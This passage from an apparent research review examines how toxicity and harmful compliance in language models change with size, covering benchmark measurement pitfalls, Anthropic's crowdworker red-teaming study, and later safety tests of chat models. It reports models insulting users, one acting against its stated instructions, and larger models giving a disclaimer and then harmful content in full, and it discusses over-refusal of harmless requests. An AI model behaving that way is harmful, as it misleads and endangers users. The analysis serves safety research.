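On ToxiGen, the relationship between model size and toxicity differs between model families. Llama 2 has no consistent trend, with toxic texts making up 21.3% of its output at 7 billion parameters, 26.1% at 13 billion, 21.2% at 34 billion and 24.6% at 70 billion. Meta suggested that more training data, or a different mix of it, might have made the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models more toxic. But compared with LLaMA models of similar size, Llama 2 was more toxic at those two sizes and less toxic at the other two,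 which a change of data doesn't readily explain. Falcon's share of toxic texts rose from 14.5% at 7 billion parameters to 23.4% at 40 billion, while MPT's was nearly the same at 7 billion (22.3%) and 30 billion (22.6%).

DeepMind's comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher seems to contradict the rule that larger models are more toxic. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 texts from Chinchilla and found an average toxicity of 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, which has four times as many parameters. They call the difference negligible. *LLaMA* treats the result as an exception and suggests that the rule may hold only within a model family.

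But Hoffmann and colleagues gave the models no prompts. Size makes no difference to unprompted toxicity even within the Gopher family, so the Chinchilla result is consistent with the Gopher results. *LLaMA* also describes its scores as comparable to Chinchilla's 0.087, while warning about differences in sampling, number of prompts and date of scoring. It doesn't mention the most important difference, which is that LLaMA was given sentences to continue, many of them chosen for their toxicity, whereas Chinchilla was given no prompt.

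### How the measuring tool distorts comparisons

The owner of Perspective API updates the classifier regularly, which can change the score a text receives. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) therefore note in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* that they collected their scores before May 2022. Scores for Gopher suggest how large such changes could be. Rae and colleagues reported an average toxicity of 0.075 for its unprompted text, and a few months later Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.081. That difference is as large as the one between Gopher and Chinchilla. Each average covers 25,000 texts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause could be an update to the classifier or a difference in how the two teams generated the texts.

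Sampling settings vary just as much. The LLaMA test used greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most likely next token, so each opening has only one continuation. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 random continuations per opening. An insult that has a 10% chance of coming next will very likely appear in 25 random draws, but greedy decoding misses it. Jain and colleagues sampled randomly at a reduced temperature, which makes unlikely tokens even rarer.

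Studies also differ in the maximum length of the continuations they score, which was 20 tokens in some, 100 for Gopher and 512 for Pythia. *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a Chinese-English model, reports that Perspective API's scores seem to rise with sentence length, so it scores only the first complete sentence of each continuation. A longer text also has more room for an insult. If the larger models in a family write longer texts, some of their extra toxicity may be due to length.

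Very short outputs cause the opposite problem. Perspective API can't score empty text, so Google's *GLaM* (2021) assigns empty outputs a toxicity of zero. Suppose a small model writes nothing a fifth of the time and averages 0.25 otherwise, while a large model always writes something and also averages 0.25. The small model looks safer, with an overall score of 0.20, only because it sometimes writes nothing. Jain and colleagues suspect a similar effect in BLOOMZ, a family of instruction-tuned models. Its smallest model had the lowest toxicity of the multilingual models they compared, but its outputs were of poor quality and averaged 96 characters, against 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

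The choice of metric alone can greatly change the measured toxicity of an open base model. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports that 7.8% of the texts from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B were toxic. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (January 2026) reports a toxicity probability for the same model of 98.75% after toxic openings and 20.33% after non-toxic ones. These percentages make sense only as the share of openings that led to at least one toxic text. The paper describes them as average scores, but that can't be right, because the model's highest scores for each toxic opening average only 0.84.

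Read that way, the 2026 figures compare four base models of nearly the same size. After non-toxic openings, the toxicity probability was 20.9% for Gemma 7B, 20.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 21.7% for Mistral 7B and 10.3% for Bloom 7B. The first three rates are close, so models from different developers evidently don't always differ much in toxicity. Bloom's rate is about half theirs, which size can't explain. After toxic openings, all four rates are above 95%, too close to the maximum to distinguish the models well. In the 2024 study, Llama 2 7B was at 9.2%, slightly above its successor. That study also covers models of similar size, so neither set of figures can show a trend with size.

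Jain and colleagues advise researchers to score old and new models again together instead of copying figures from earlier papers. This will soon be impossible with the usual tool, Perspective API, which will stay active only until December 31, 2026. Its owner won't offer direct help with moving to a replacement, according to the service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for how researchers build and maintain shared measuring tools. After the closure, researchers can still compare old and new models by scoring all the generated texts with a fixed, open classifier, but only if the original teams kept the texts as well as the average scores.

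### One body of training text, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters

The best evidence that model size doesn't affect harmful output rates avoids most of these problems. Wang, Ping and colleagues tested five models trained on the same English text, the largest with about 4,200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every opening in RealToxicityPrompts.

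| Nvidia model | Toxic opening: at least one toxic text in 25 | Non-toxic opening: at least one toxic text in 25 | All openings: average of the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 88% | 48% | 0.56 |
| 357 million | 90% | 49% | 0.57 |
| 1.3 billion | 90% | 51% | 0.57 |
| 8.3 billion | 89% | 50% | 0.57 |
| 530 billion | 88% | 51% | 0.57 |

Average accuracy on nine language tasks rose from 46.7% to 64.6% as the models got larger, but toxicity hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that toxicity comes from the training data, not the size of the model.

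There is a slight increase after non-toxic openings, from 48% to 51%. With tens of thousands of openings, this is too large to be chance. But it is too small to matter much in practice, so "about equally toxic" is a fair description of these figures.

The result contradicts the Gopher study less than it appears to. Both metrics that Wang and colleagues used depend on the most toxic of 25 texts. By those metrics, toxicity has no clear trend in Gopher either. The average of the highest scores after non-toxic openings was 0.43 for both the smallest and the largest model. The increase in Gopher appears in average toxicity after toxic openings, which Wang and colleagues don't report. Anthropic's models also became steadily more toxic on average as size increased, with the same source of openings and the same limit of 20 tokens. So average toxicity may well increase with size in the Nvidia models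 too, even though these metrics can't show it.

The Pythia result is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's, because the chance of at least one toxic text rose by about 12 percentage points across the Pythia models. Part of that increase comes from a 70-million-parameter model, smaller than any Nvidia tested, but the chance still rises by about 6 points from the 160-million-parameter model to the largest.

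Text length may explain the rest of the disagreement. The Pythia openings and continuations were far longer, which gave weak models more room to drift from the opening. A 20-token continuation does little more than finish the sentence, and even a small model can usually do that in the same tone. Memorised training text may also have raised the larger Pythia models' scores. Testing the Nvidia models with long openings and average scores could separate these explanations.

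Wang and colleagues' comparison of model sizes held the training data fixed, so it can't support their conclusion about training data, but their other experiments provide some support. When they trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on text selected for low toxicity, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 fell from 59% to 43% across all openings. Further training on the least toxic half of the model's own writing lowered it to as little as 37%. Across the five sizes, that chance varied by only 2 points. Size did affect how well this treatment worked, with toxic outputs falling by 37% in the 8.3-billion-parameter model but by only 27% in the largest.

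When the training data is held fixed, toxicity differs mainly between very small models and all larger ones. In Pythia and the EleutherAI series, most of the rise in average toxicity happens below about 1.3 billion parameters. For base models between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, the training text usually predicts toxicity better than size does. LLaMA's jump at 65 billion parameters and the steady rise in Anthropic's models up to 52 billion are the main reasons to doubt that the effect of size always levels off so early.

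## Plain, prompted and safety-trained models compared across sizes

The toxicity of a base model's output depends on its training text and on the text that comes before its reply. Starting the prompt with a description of a polite assistant can stop toxicity from rising with model size, without changing the parameters. This protection is weak against people trying to get harmful output. When Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack its models, the plain 52-billion-parameter model was about as easy to attack as the 2.7-billion-parameter one, and a polite prompt made little difference. Safety training has larger effects, but in recent tuned families the larger models are sometimes safer and sometimes less safe than the smaller ones.

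### Polite prompts and fixed openings

Rae and colleagues turned Gopher into a chatbot without further training by putting a prompt before each conversation. The prompt describes an assistant that should be "respectful, polite, and inclusive" and may decline certain kinds of question, then gives the start of a conversation with an invented user. Over 1,400 ratings, raters split evenly between this prompted version and one trained further on 5 billion tokens of dialogue.

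To measure toxicity, Rae and colleagues adapted RealToxicityPrompts so that a user made the toxic remark and the model replied. With the dialogue prompt, toxicity tended to fall slightly as models grew from 117 million parameters, except after the most toxic remarks. The researchers also compared each model's toxicity after all the highly toxic openings with that of the 44-million-parameter model. The prompted models stayed near that baseline at every size, while the plain models rose above it.

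Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern with a much longer prompt, about 4,600 words of invented conversations. In all 14 conversations, the assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt lowered average toxicity after non-toxic openings. When the openings were toxic, it lowered toxicity more in larger models, with the bigger reductions starting at around 12 billion parameters.

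The prompt also affected behaviour that it doesn't demonstrate, since none of its 14 conversations shows the assistant resisting a harmful request. Askell and colleagues wrote roughly 50 harmlessness tests, each with a better and a worse response, and checked which one the model favoured. With the prompt, larger models tended to favour the better response more often than smaller ones.

Larger models make better use of the text they are given, which can explain both these trends and the plain models' rising toxicity. They continue an insult with more abuse when it appears on its own. But when a user says something rude in a long, polite conversation, the likely continuation is a polite reply, and larger models are better at predicting that too. Rae and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for Gopher.

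The earlier tone-matching formula needs only two more quantities to cover the prompt. It already has the toxic share of all web text ($b$), the toxic share of what follows rude text ($q$) and how well a model uses tone ($\lambda$). Let $s$ be the share of toxic replies when the rude text comes from a user talking to a polite assistant, and let $\mu$ be how far the model takes the earlier prompt into account, from 0 to 1. The rate of toxic replies is then

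$$m=(1-\lambda)\,b+\lambda\,\big[(1-\mu)\,q+\mu\,s\big]$$

Suppose that $b$ is 1%, $q$ is 40% and $s$ is 2%. Without a prompt, $\mu$ is zero.

| Invented model | No prompt | Polite prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small ($\lambda=0.25$, $\mu=0.1$ with the prompt) | 11% | 10% |
| Large ($\lambda=0.9$, $\mu=0.8$ with the prompt) | 36% | 9% |

The small model's output depends little on the prompt, so its rate barely falls. The large model's rate falls by 27 percentage points, so with the prompt, the rate decreases slightly with size instead of rising steeply. The exception for the most toxic remarks also fits if people respond to extreme abuse with abuse more often, even in conversations that began politely. In that case $s$ is higher, and a model that uses its context well will still write some toxic replies.

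Programming tests provide separate evidence that small models can't make good use of a long prompt. Askell and colleagues gave their models coding problems with and without the prompt of 14 conversations. The smaller models did worse with the prompt, apparently because it interfered with the task, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better.

Meta's LLaMA family is a counterexample, because asking its largest model to be polite made it more toxic. The request was a single line, and a model may need a longer example of a polite assistant before the prompt outweighs a rude opening. Testing LLaMA with the 14 conversations would show whether length is the reason.

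A fixed list of rude remarks is also a fairly easy test. Rae and colleagues describe parallel work that used Gopher itself to write questions that would provoke the prompted model. The prompted model insulted the user and repeated discriminatory jokes from its training data. It occasionally mentioned that its instructions prohibited something and then did it anyway.

### Anthropic's red-teaming experiment

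In August 2022, Anthropic published a much larger test with human attackers. Ganguli and colleagues used models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters from the family that Askell and colleagues had studied. They made four versions of each size, including the plain model and the model prompted with the 14 polite conversations.

The other two versions rely on a preference model, which was trained on crowdworkers' choices to score responses for harmlessness. In rejection sampling, the prompted model writes 16 responses, the preference model scores them, and the user sees only the two with the highest scores. In RLHF, training changes the prompted model's parameters so that it writes high-scoring responses. Rejection sampling takes extra computing power for every reply, while RLHF takes it during training.

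The prompted models didn't need to carry the 14 conversations in front of every chat, because the researchers used a method called context distillation. If $C$ is the prompt and $X$ is any other text, the method trains a new model $p_\theta$ to give $X$ the same probabilities that the original model $p_0$ gives it after reading $C$. It does this by minimising the difference between the two distributions:

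$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Distillation produces a model that behaves as if the prompt were in its context. Training directly on the prompt would have a different effect. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context predicts 64 next, whereas training on the list teaches a model to assign a higher probability to such lists, but not to start a new text with 64.

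The 324 attackers were crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. The researchers assigned them to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were talking to. Almost half of their 38,961 attacks were on the largest prompted model, because those conversations supplied the training data for the preference models.

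| Version | Attacks at 2.7 billion | Attacks at 13 billion | Attacks at 52 billion | Harmlessness score as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 | Flat |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 | Flat |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 | Improves |

Across all models, workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. Their ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four versions. The prompted models were about as easy to attack as the plain ones. Rejection sampling gave the most protection, though Ganguli and colleagues believe it often did so by making the models evasive.

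The second measure was the lowest harmlessness score that any of the model's responses received in a conversation. By this measure too, the plain, prompted and rejection-sampling models were about as harmful at 52 billion parameters as at 2.7 billion. Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest one matched the rejection-sampling models.

Both the flat trend and the failure of the prompt surprised the researchers, because they had found the opposite in earlier tests with fixed openings. They suggest that fixed openings are less adversarial than a conversation with someone who wants the model to misbehave. If larger models use context better, that could also help explain the results. The attacker writes part of the context in a conversation, and after a few hostile turns a harmful reply may be a likely continuation even if the chat began with a polite prompt.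 The largest prompted model even looked somewhat more harmful than the largest plain one by the harmlessness score.

### Could the experiment have missed a trend?

A flat trend in a sample of this size rules out a large effect, but it could hide a small one. Suppose two models really have the same success rate $p$, and workers attack them $n_1$ and $n_2$ times. In 95% of such experiments, the measured difference will be smaller than

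$$1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

The smallest plain model was attacked 1,151 times and the largest 1,414 times. At a success rate of 35%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their success rates is 3.7 percentage points. If the true rates were 35% and 38%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

That calculation treats every attack as independent, but about 50 workers made 80% of them. Some workers were much better at attacking than others, so a hundred attacks by one person provide less information than one attack each by a hundred people. If, for illustration, a separate group of 50 workers made all the attacks on each plain model, and the outcomes of any one worker's attacks had a correlation of 0.1, the margin would grow to about 7 points. It would be smaller if the same people attacked both models,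 because their skill would partly cancel out.

To check whether differences between workers could have distorted their results, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline and allowed for how harmful the worker's stated plan was. The main results held, which makes it unlikely that the best attackers happened to get the smallest models and so hid a real increase with size.

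The design also made large changes in the models' behaviour easier to notice. Workers saw two responses at each turn, or eight over four turns. If each response independently has a 5% chance of being clearly harmful, the chance that at least one of the eight is clearly harmful is 34%. Doubling the rate per response to 10% raises that chance to 57%, which is far outside even the wider margin. So the largest plain model probably didn't produce harmful responses close to twice as often as the smallest.

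Disagreement between raters makes small differences harder to see. Three reviewers re-rated each of 1,000 attacks on the largest prompted and RLHF models. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as successful attacks and all others as failures.

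Rating errors make differences between models look smaller. If a third of attacks really succeed and each rater judges 86% of conversations correctly, kappa would be about 0.49. A real difference of 5 points between two models would then appear as only 3.6 points, just inside the smaller margin above. The reviewers rated only 52-billion-parameter models, so nobody knows whether agreement is worse for small models, whose replies may be harder to interpret.

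The range of sizes may matter more than any of these problems. In Pythia, toxicity stopped rising at around 2.8 billion parameters, and the smallest model in the red-teaming experiment had 2.7 billion. If red-team success follows the same curve, most of the increase would occur below the smallest size tested. The experiment can't show whether a plain model with 100 million parameters is harder to attack than a larger one. The flat trend is still a little surprising, because average toxicity in Anthropic's own model family kept rising up to 52 billion parameters.

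### What a successful attack can hide

Human attackers adapt to the model they are attacking, which tends to even out success rates across models. For example, a worker might ask a small model for advice on lying to a landlord, get a muddled reply, then get the model to insult landlords instead and rate the attack a success. A larger model might give usable advice at once, which also counts as one success. On a fixed list of requests, the muddled reply would count as a failed attack, and the small model would look safer than the larger one.

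Most attacks in the study aimed at harms that require little ability from the model. In the sample that reviewers labelled, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating. Some workers reused a simple template to get insults because they earned more by finishing faster. The researchers saw no attempts to get the model to write harmful code, although its training data included code.

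Crowdworkers also may not be able to tell a useful technical answer from a confident but wrong one, and Ganguli and colleagues say they don't know whether their workers had the expertise to do so. They asked workers how harmful and actionable the responses were, but saw no clear signal and didn't report the results. If workers give a 4 to both a small model's nonsense and a large model's correct instructions, the success rate stays flat while the possible harm rises (a later section covers the severity of technical answers).

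Askell and colleagues had already raised doubts about such raters. In about 6,000 comparisons, Mechanical Turk workers chatted with two prompted models at a time and chose the more helpful and honest response. The models' ratings rose steadily from about 200 million to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues blamed the raters' limited training and incentive to finish quickly, rather than concluding that the two largest models were equally capable.

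### How strong is the evidence for RLHF?

The claim that RLHF models become harder to attack with size depends on the harmlessness score, because the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF models should do well on this score by design, since they are trained to maximize it. Larger models may simply be better at learning what the preference model rewards.

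The workers' ratings are a more independent test. The smallest RLHF model received 2,498 attacks and the largest received 3,081. If the attacks are independent and about 35% succeed, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two models' success rates is about 2.5 points, so a large improvement should have shown up in the ratings. There may have been a smaller one, since attacks that workers rated as more successful tended to have lower harmlessness scores.

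Each RLHF model also learned from a preference model of its own size, so the largest may have had the best preference model. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because rejection sampling paired models in the same way and showed no trend. The smaller RLHF models scored worse than rejection sampling, while the largest scored about the same. This suggests that large models learn the preference model's standard more fully, at least according to the preference model's own scores.

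Even the largest RLHF model sometimes produced very harmful responses. The researchers also found kinds of attack that worked on the RLHF model but don't appear in the crowdworkers' data, so the measured success rates may understate what a skilled attacker could do.

### LaMDA before and after safety training

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues at Google (2022) trained dialogue models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and other web text. Crowdworkers labelled the models' responses against safety objectives, which covered risks of harm and unfair bias.

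Before any further training, larger LaMDA models gave replies that made more sense and were more specific and interesting. Safety improved less with size and stayed far below the level of human-written responses. The researchers then trained the model further and used the workers' labels to train a classifier that detects and removes unsafe replies. Together, these steps raised safety significantly, but not to the human level.

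In both LaMDA and the red-teaming study, scale alone did little for safety. However, LaMDA's untuned models became somewhat safer with size, while the red-teaming study found a flat trend. The training data may be one reason for the difference. LaMDA's base training included more than a billion public dialogues, and a model trained on many ordinary conversations may be more likely to produce civil replies. The evaluation method may be another reason, because a model has fewer chances to fail in ordinary dialogue than in a conversation with someone who is trying to provoke it.

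In the LaMDA paper, Thoppilan and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% for making sense. They therefore also rated whether a reply was specific to the conversation. The program that gives only those two answers would presumably score close to 100% for safety, so a high safety rating doesn't mean that a model is useful.

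### Size and safety in recent tuned models

Results from 2025 and 2026 don't support a general rule that safety training works better or worse on larger models, though the 2022 finding on RLHF is now often repeated as a rule that it works better. The newer results come from chat models with modern safety training, so they aren't direct evidence about base models.

The clearest recent counterexample is Google's Gemma 3. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used a language model to write new harmful requests based on reports of real incidents, so that no tested model could have seen them in training. Another model judged whether each response was safe. The table compares the results with the average from a set of fixed, public safety tests.

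| Gemma 3 chat model | Safe on fixed public tests | Safe on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93.3% | 93.8% |
| 4 billion | 92.5% | 91.4% |
| 12 billion | 92.4% | 84.4% |
| 27 billion | 92.2% | 85.5% |

On the new requests, the largest model gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as the smallest (14.5% against 6.2%). The test has about 1,770 requests, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points. The fixed tests show almost none of this difference, partly because their average mixes whether a model refuses harmful requests with whether a classifier flags the words in its output.

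Deniz and colleagues read responses to a separate set of attacks and found that the larger Gemma model often began with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full. An opening disclaimer therefore doesn't show that the tuning worked.

The gap may be smaller on a typical set of harmful requests. The researchers favoured requests on which models disagreed, because these are best for ranking models, but this tends to widen the differences. The larger Gemma 3 models were also trained on up to seven times as much text as the smallest, so their parameter counts may not be the cause of the gap. A judge that marks answers only as safe or unsafe also marks the smallest model's answer as safe when the model failed to understand the harmful request.

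In the same test, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 chat models with 4 billion to 122 billion parameters gave safe answers to 98–99% of the new requests. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did so for 51.7%. The differences between developers are far larger than the 9-point range within Gemma 3.

Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend from Gemma 3 in *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models*. They gave 70 models 509 harmful requests related to software, such as writing malware, and used a classifier to sort the responses into refusals, harmless answers, answers with a warning, and harmful answers. Larger models gave fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.27 with size) and refused slightly more often (0.21).

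These correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.27 means size accounts for about 7% of the variation between models. If all 70 models were included, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.47 to −0.04. But the researchers had to leave out models whose size isn't public, and with only 50 models the interval would barely include zero.

The comparison also mixes models from many developers, so it has the same problem as the pooled toxicity studies. Independent developers had tuned several of the most harmful models in the study to avoid refusing. If those models are mostly small, they could produce the whole correlation even if size had no effect within any family. Repeating the calculation within each family would check this.

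*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 models respond when users want approval for something unsafe, such as an extreme diet, but don't ask for anything openly dangerous. A response counts as safe if, for example, it points out the risks, suggests an alternative or advises professional help. The models' scores ranged from 70% to nearly 100%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o mini, as did Google's Gemini Pro than Gemini Flash. But some smaller models from Anthropic and Mistral matched or beat their larger counterparts. Newer models also did better than older ones of comparable size, such as an updated version of DeepSeek V3 compared with the original. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that better training methods and safety tuning may be responsible.

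Developers' choices also affect how many harmless requests a model refuses. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that 21 models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. This rate had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models helped with harmful requests. Deniz and colleagues instead found a strong positive link between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The studies may disagree because they used different harmful requests. Several of the 21 models almost never complied with those in the first study, which leaves little variation to correlate, whereas many leading models failed on those in *SSP-Bench*.

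*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a recent review by Canale (2026), finds the same lack of agreement in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. It sorts published results by whether the problem gets worse, gets better or stays the same as models grow, and jailbreaks appear under all three headings. One type of attack takes less effort on larger models. Canale lists Ganguli and colleagues' RLHF models as improving with size and their other models as flat. Another study found no correlation with size within families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the comparisons in the review cover only two to five sizes from one family, so a developer who changed the training recipe between sizes could easily create or hide a trend.

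## The argument that incoherence makes small base models look safe

A judge that labels every answer either safe or unsafe gives a model the same credit for missing a harmful request as for refusing it. Small base models miss requests often, so their low rates of harmful help may come from weak ability alone. On this view, larger base models are more dangerous. The argument has four steps:

1. Small base models rarely give harmful help, because their answers miss the request or make no sense.
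2. Such failures become rarer as models grow.
3. Among the answers that do make sense, the share that complies with the request doesn't fall enough with size to cancel this.
4. So harmful compliance rises with size.

The rest of this section tests the first two steps. The third depends on how often base models of each size refuse and comply, which the next two sections cover.

*Nevermind* (2024) contains an early version of the argument. In its tests, models with 7 billion parameters seemed to resist requests to disregard their earlier instructions, while larger models complied. The paper's explanation is that the small models were worse at following instructions of any kind.

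### Three shares that make up the rate

Let $c$ be the share of a model's answers that are coherent and on topic, $w$ the share of those that comply, and $s$ the share of the compliant answers that contain real harmful substance. The rate of harmful compliance is then

$$H=c\times w\times s$$

This is true by definition, because each share counts only the answers that passed the previous step. Three hypothetical base models show how the parts can combine.

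| Invented base model | Coherent and on topic ($c$) | Of those, comply ($w$) | Of those, have real substance ($s$) | Harmful compliance ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15% | 90% | 40% | 5% |
| Large, complies often | 95% | 50% | 90% | 43% |
| Large, complies rarely | 95% | 2.5% | 90% | 2% |

The small model complies in 90% of its coherent answers, but few of its answers are coherent, so it gives harmful help only 5% of the time. The first large model complies in half of its coherent answers, yet it gives harmful help about eight times as often as the small model. The second large model gives harmful help less often than the small one, but only because it almost never complies.

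With $S$ for the small model and $L$ for the large one, harmful compliance rises with size if

$$\frac{w_L}{w_S}>\frac{c_S\,s_S}{c_L\,s_L}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.07, so compliance among coherent answers would have to fall from 90% to about 6% before the large model was as safe as the small one. If the two models were equally coherent and their compliant answers equally substantial, the right-hand side would be 1, and any fall in compliance would make the larger model safer. The argument is therefore strongest over the range of sizes where coherence is still growing quickly.

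$w$ covers different requests for different models, which complicates comparisons. A small model may understand only the simplest requests, and if people usually answer those freely on the web, its $w$ will be high for reasons unrelated to its size. Comparing two models only on requests that both understood would avoid this problem.

### Misses that count as refusals

The Hausa study is an extreme case of failed answers being counted as refusals. Because their judge had no label for nonsense, Lemofouet and colleagues recorded a perfect refusal rate, even though 96.2% of the "refusals" were in poor Hausa. The model answered a question about shoplifting with a muddled description of the shop. The researchers wrote "no refusal" in their notes on that answer, but it still counted towards the perfect score. The model also failed on harmless questions. When asked what *dahu* (a millet dish) is,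 it replied in Chinese.

The refusal rate also did not change when the model's Hausa improved. Lemofouet and colleagues trained four more versions on Hausa examples of safe answers. The share of responses to harmful prompts that were in medium- or high-quality Hausa ranged from about 5% to 45% across these versions, but all four had a refusal rate of 100%.

The model was tuned, so its weak Hausa is only a proxy for the weak general ability of a small base model. The study also can't show how often the model would comply if it understood the questions, which is what matters for a larger model.

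A second study from October 2026 comes closer to an answer because it separates refusals from failures. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten chat models 296 harmful requests in seven languages. Before answering, each model could fetch a web page that directly assisted with the request. One language model judged whether the answers were harmful, and an automated audit sorted a sample of the harmless answers into refusals and failures.

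Four of the models, which have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, correctly summarised the aim of 99.2% of the English requests, but between 10% and 48% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

| Answers from the four small models | English requests | Requests in the four other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Failed (generic, mistaken or incoherent) | 8.2% | 22.0% |
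| Refused | about 25% | about 25% |

The models gave fewer harmful answers in the languages they handled poorly, but they didn't refuse more often. The share of answers that didn't fail, $c$, fell from about 92% in English to 78% in the other languages. Among those answers, the harmful share ($w\times s$) was 70% in English and 68% in the other languages, so nearly all of the apparent gain in safety came from failed answers.

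Nawal and colleagues also compared each translated request with the same request in English, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The harm rate was about the same as in English when the model had understood the translation (71.0% against 67.9%), and lower when it hadn't (53.7% against 63.8%). This fits the first step of the argument, although the models still responded harmfully to more than half of the requests they had misunderstood. They may have done so by copying from the fetched page, which takes little understanding. A base model answering from its own knowledge has no page to copy from, so misunderstanding probably lowers its harm rate by more.

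Testing a model in a language it knows poorly is an imperfect substitute for testing a smaller model, as the results for the study's commercial models show. These models understood most of the translated requests, but refusals made up a smaller share of their answers, and their average harm rate rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the same four languages. A poorly known language can apparently weaken a chat model's safety training as well as its ability to answer. Base models have no safety training, so only the loss of ability applies to them.

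*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text. It compared two models with versions built for reasoning and found that better understanding of the prompt was associated with more harmful answers. It concludes that some models look safe because they don't understand the question.

### Misses that count as harm

Garbled answers can also raise a harm rate. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. One task was answering multiple-choice school science questions, where the correct response is a single letter. Some of the models had learned this format so thoroughly that they answered the harmful questions with a single letter too.

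Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these single-letter answers unsafe, even though a lone letter can't help anyone do harm. After the science training, the harm rate it measured rose from 27% to 49% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 7% to 36% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers attribute these results to a lack of capability, which the classifier mislabelled as a lack of safety.

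They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model (here GPT-2) predicts a text. Garbled text usually has a high perplexity. Across versions of the 4-billion-parameter model, the harm rate rose with perplexity.

To see what such errors do to a comparison of sizes, suppose that a judge is right about every coherent answer but labels a share $f$ of the misses harmful. The measured rate is then

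$$H_{\text{measured}}=H+(1-c)\,f$$

If $f$ is 30%, the small invented model's rate rises from 5% to 31%, because 85% of its answers are misses. The two large models' rates barely change, from 43% to 44% and from 2% to 4%. Most of the gap between the small model and the more compliant large one disappears. The small model's rate also appears to be about eight times that of the large model that rarely complies, when the true ratio is less than three.

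The Hausa study has a different kind of error. When a judge marks every miss as safe, the rate of harmful compliance is still correct, and the mistake comes when researchers describe the remaining answers as refusals. Marking misses as harmful inflates the rate itself, most of all for the least coherent models.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found further signs that judges are least reliable on small models. They compared Llama Guard with a second judge that checks only whether an answer complies, this time on models trained to follow general instructions. The two judges' scores agreed better for larger models. For the 1-billion-parameter model, one score often rose during training while the other fell. The researchers suspect that the small model's less coherent answers made the judges less accurate.

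### What separate labels would show

Suppose two models each give harmful help with 5 out of 100 requests. The first answers 85 requests incoherently and refuses 10, while the second answers 5 incoherently and refuses 90. A judge that labels answers only as safe or harmful would score both models as 95% safe. Separate labels for incoherent, refused and complied would show that the first model complied in a third of its coherent answers, and the second in about one in twenty.

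The separate counts also give a rough forecast for a larger model in the same family. If each model stopped missing requests but kept the same ratio of compliance to refusal, the first would comply with 33 of 100 requests and the second with about 5. This assumes that the requests a model now misses are like the ones it can handle. Harder requests may draw more or fewer refusals, so researchers would need to test the larger model.

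*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives each model a harmfulness score, a coherence score and a refusal rate, but these three averages are less informative than one label per answer. If half of a model's answers are incoherent and a third count as refusals, a reader can't tell from the averages whether the refusals are among the coherent answers.

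Nawal and colleagues labeled individual answers in their audit. For English requests, refusals made up 70% of the harmless answers from the four small models and 91% of those from the commercial models. For Lao requests, the figures were 23% and 88%. Most of the small models' harmless answers in Lao were therefore failures rather than refusals.

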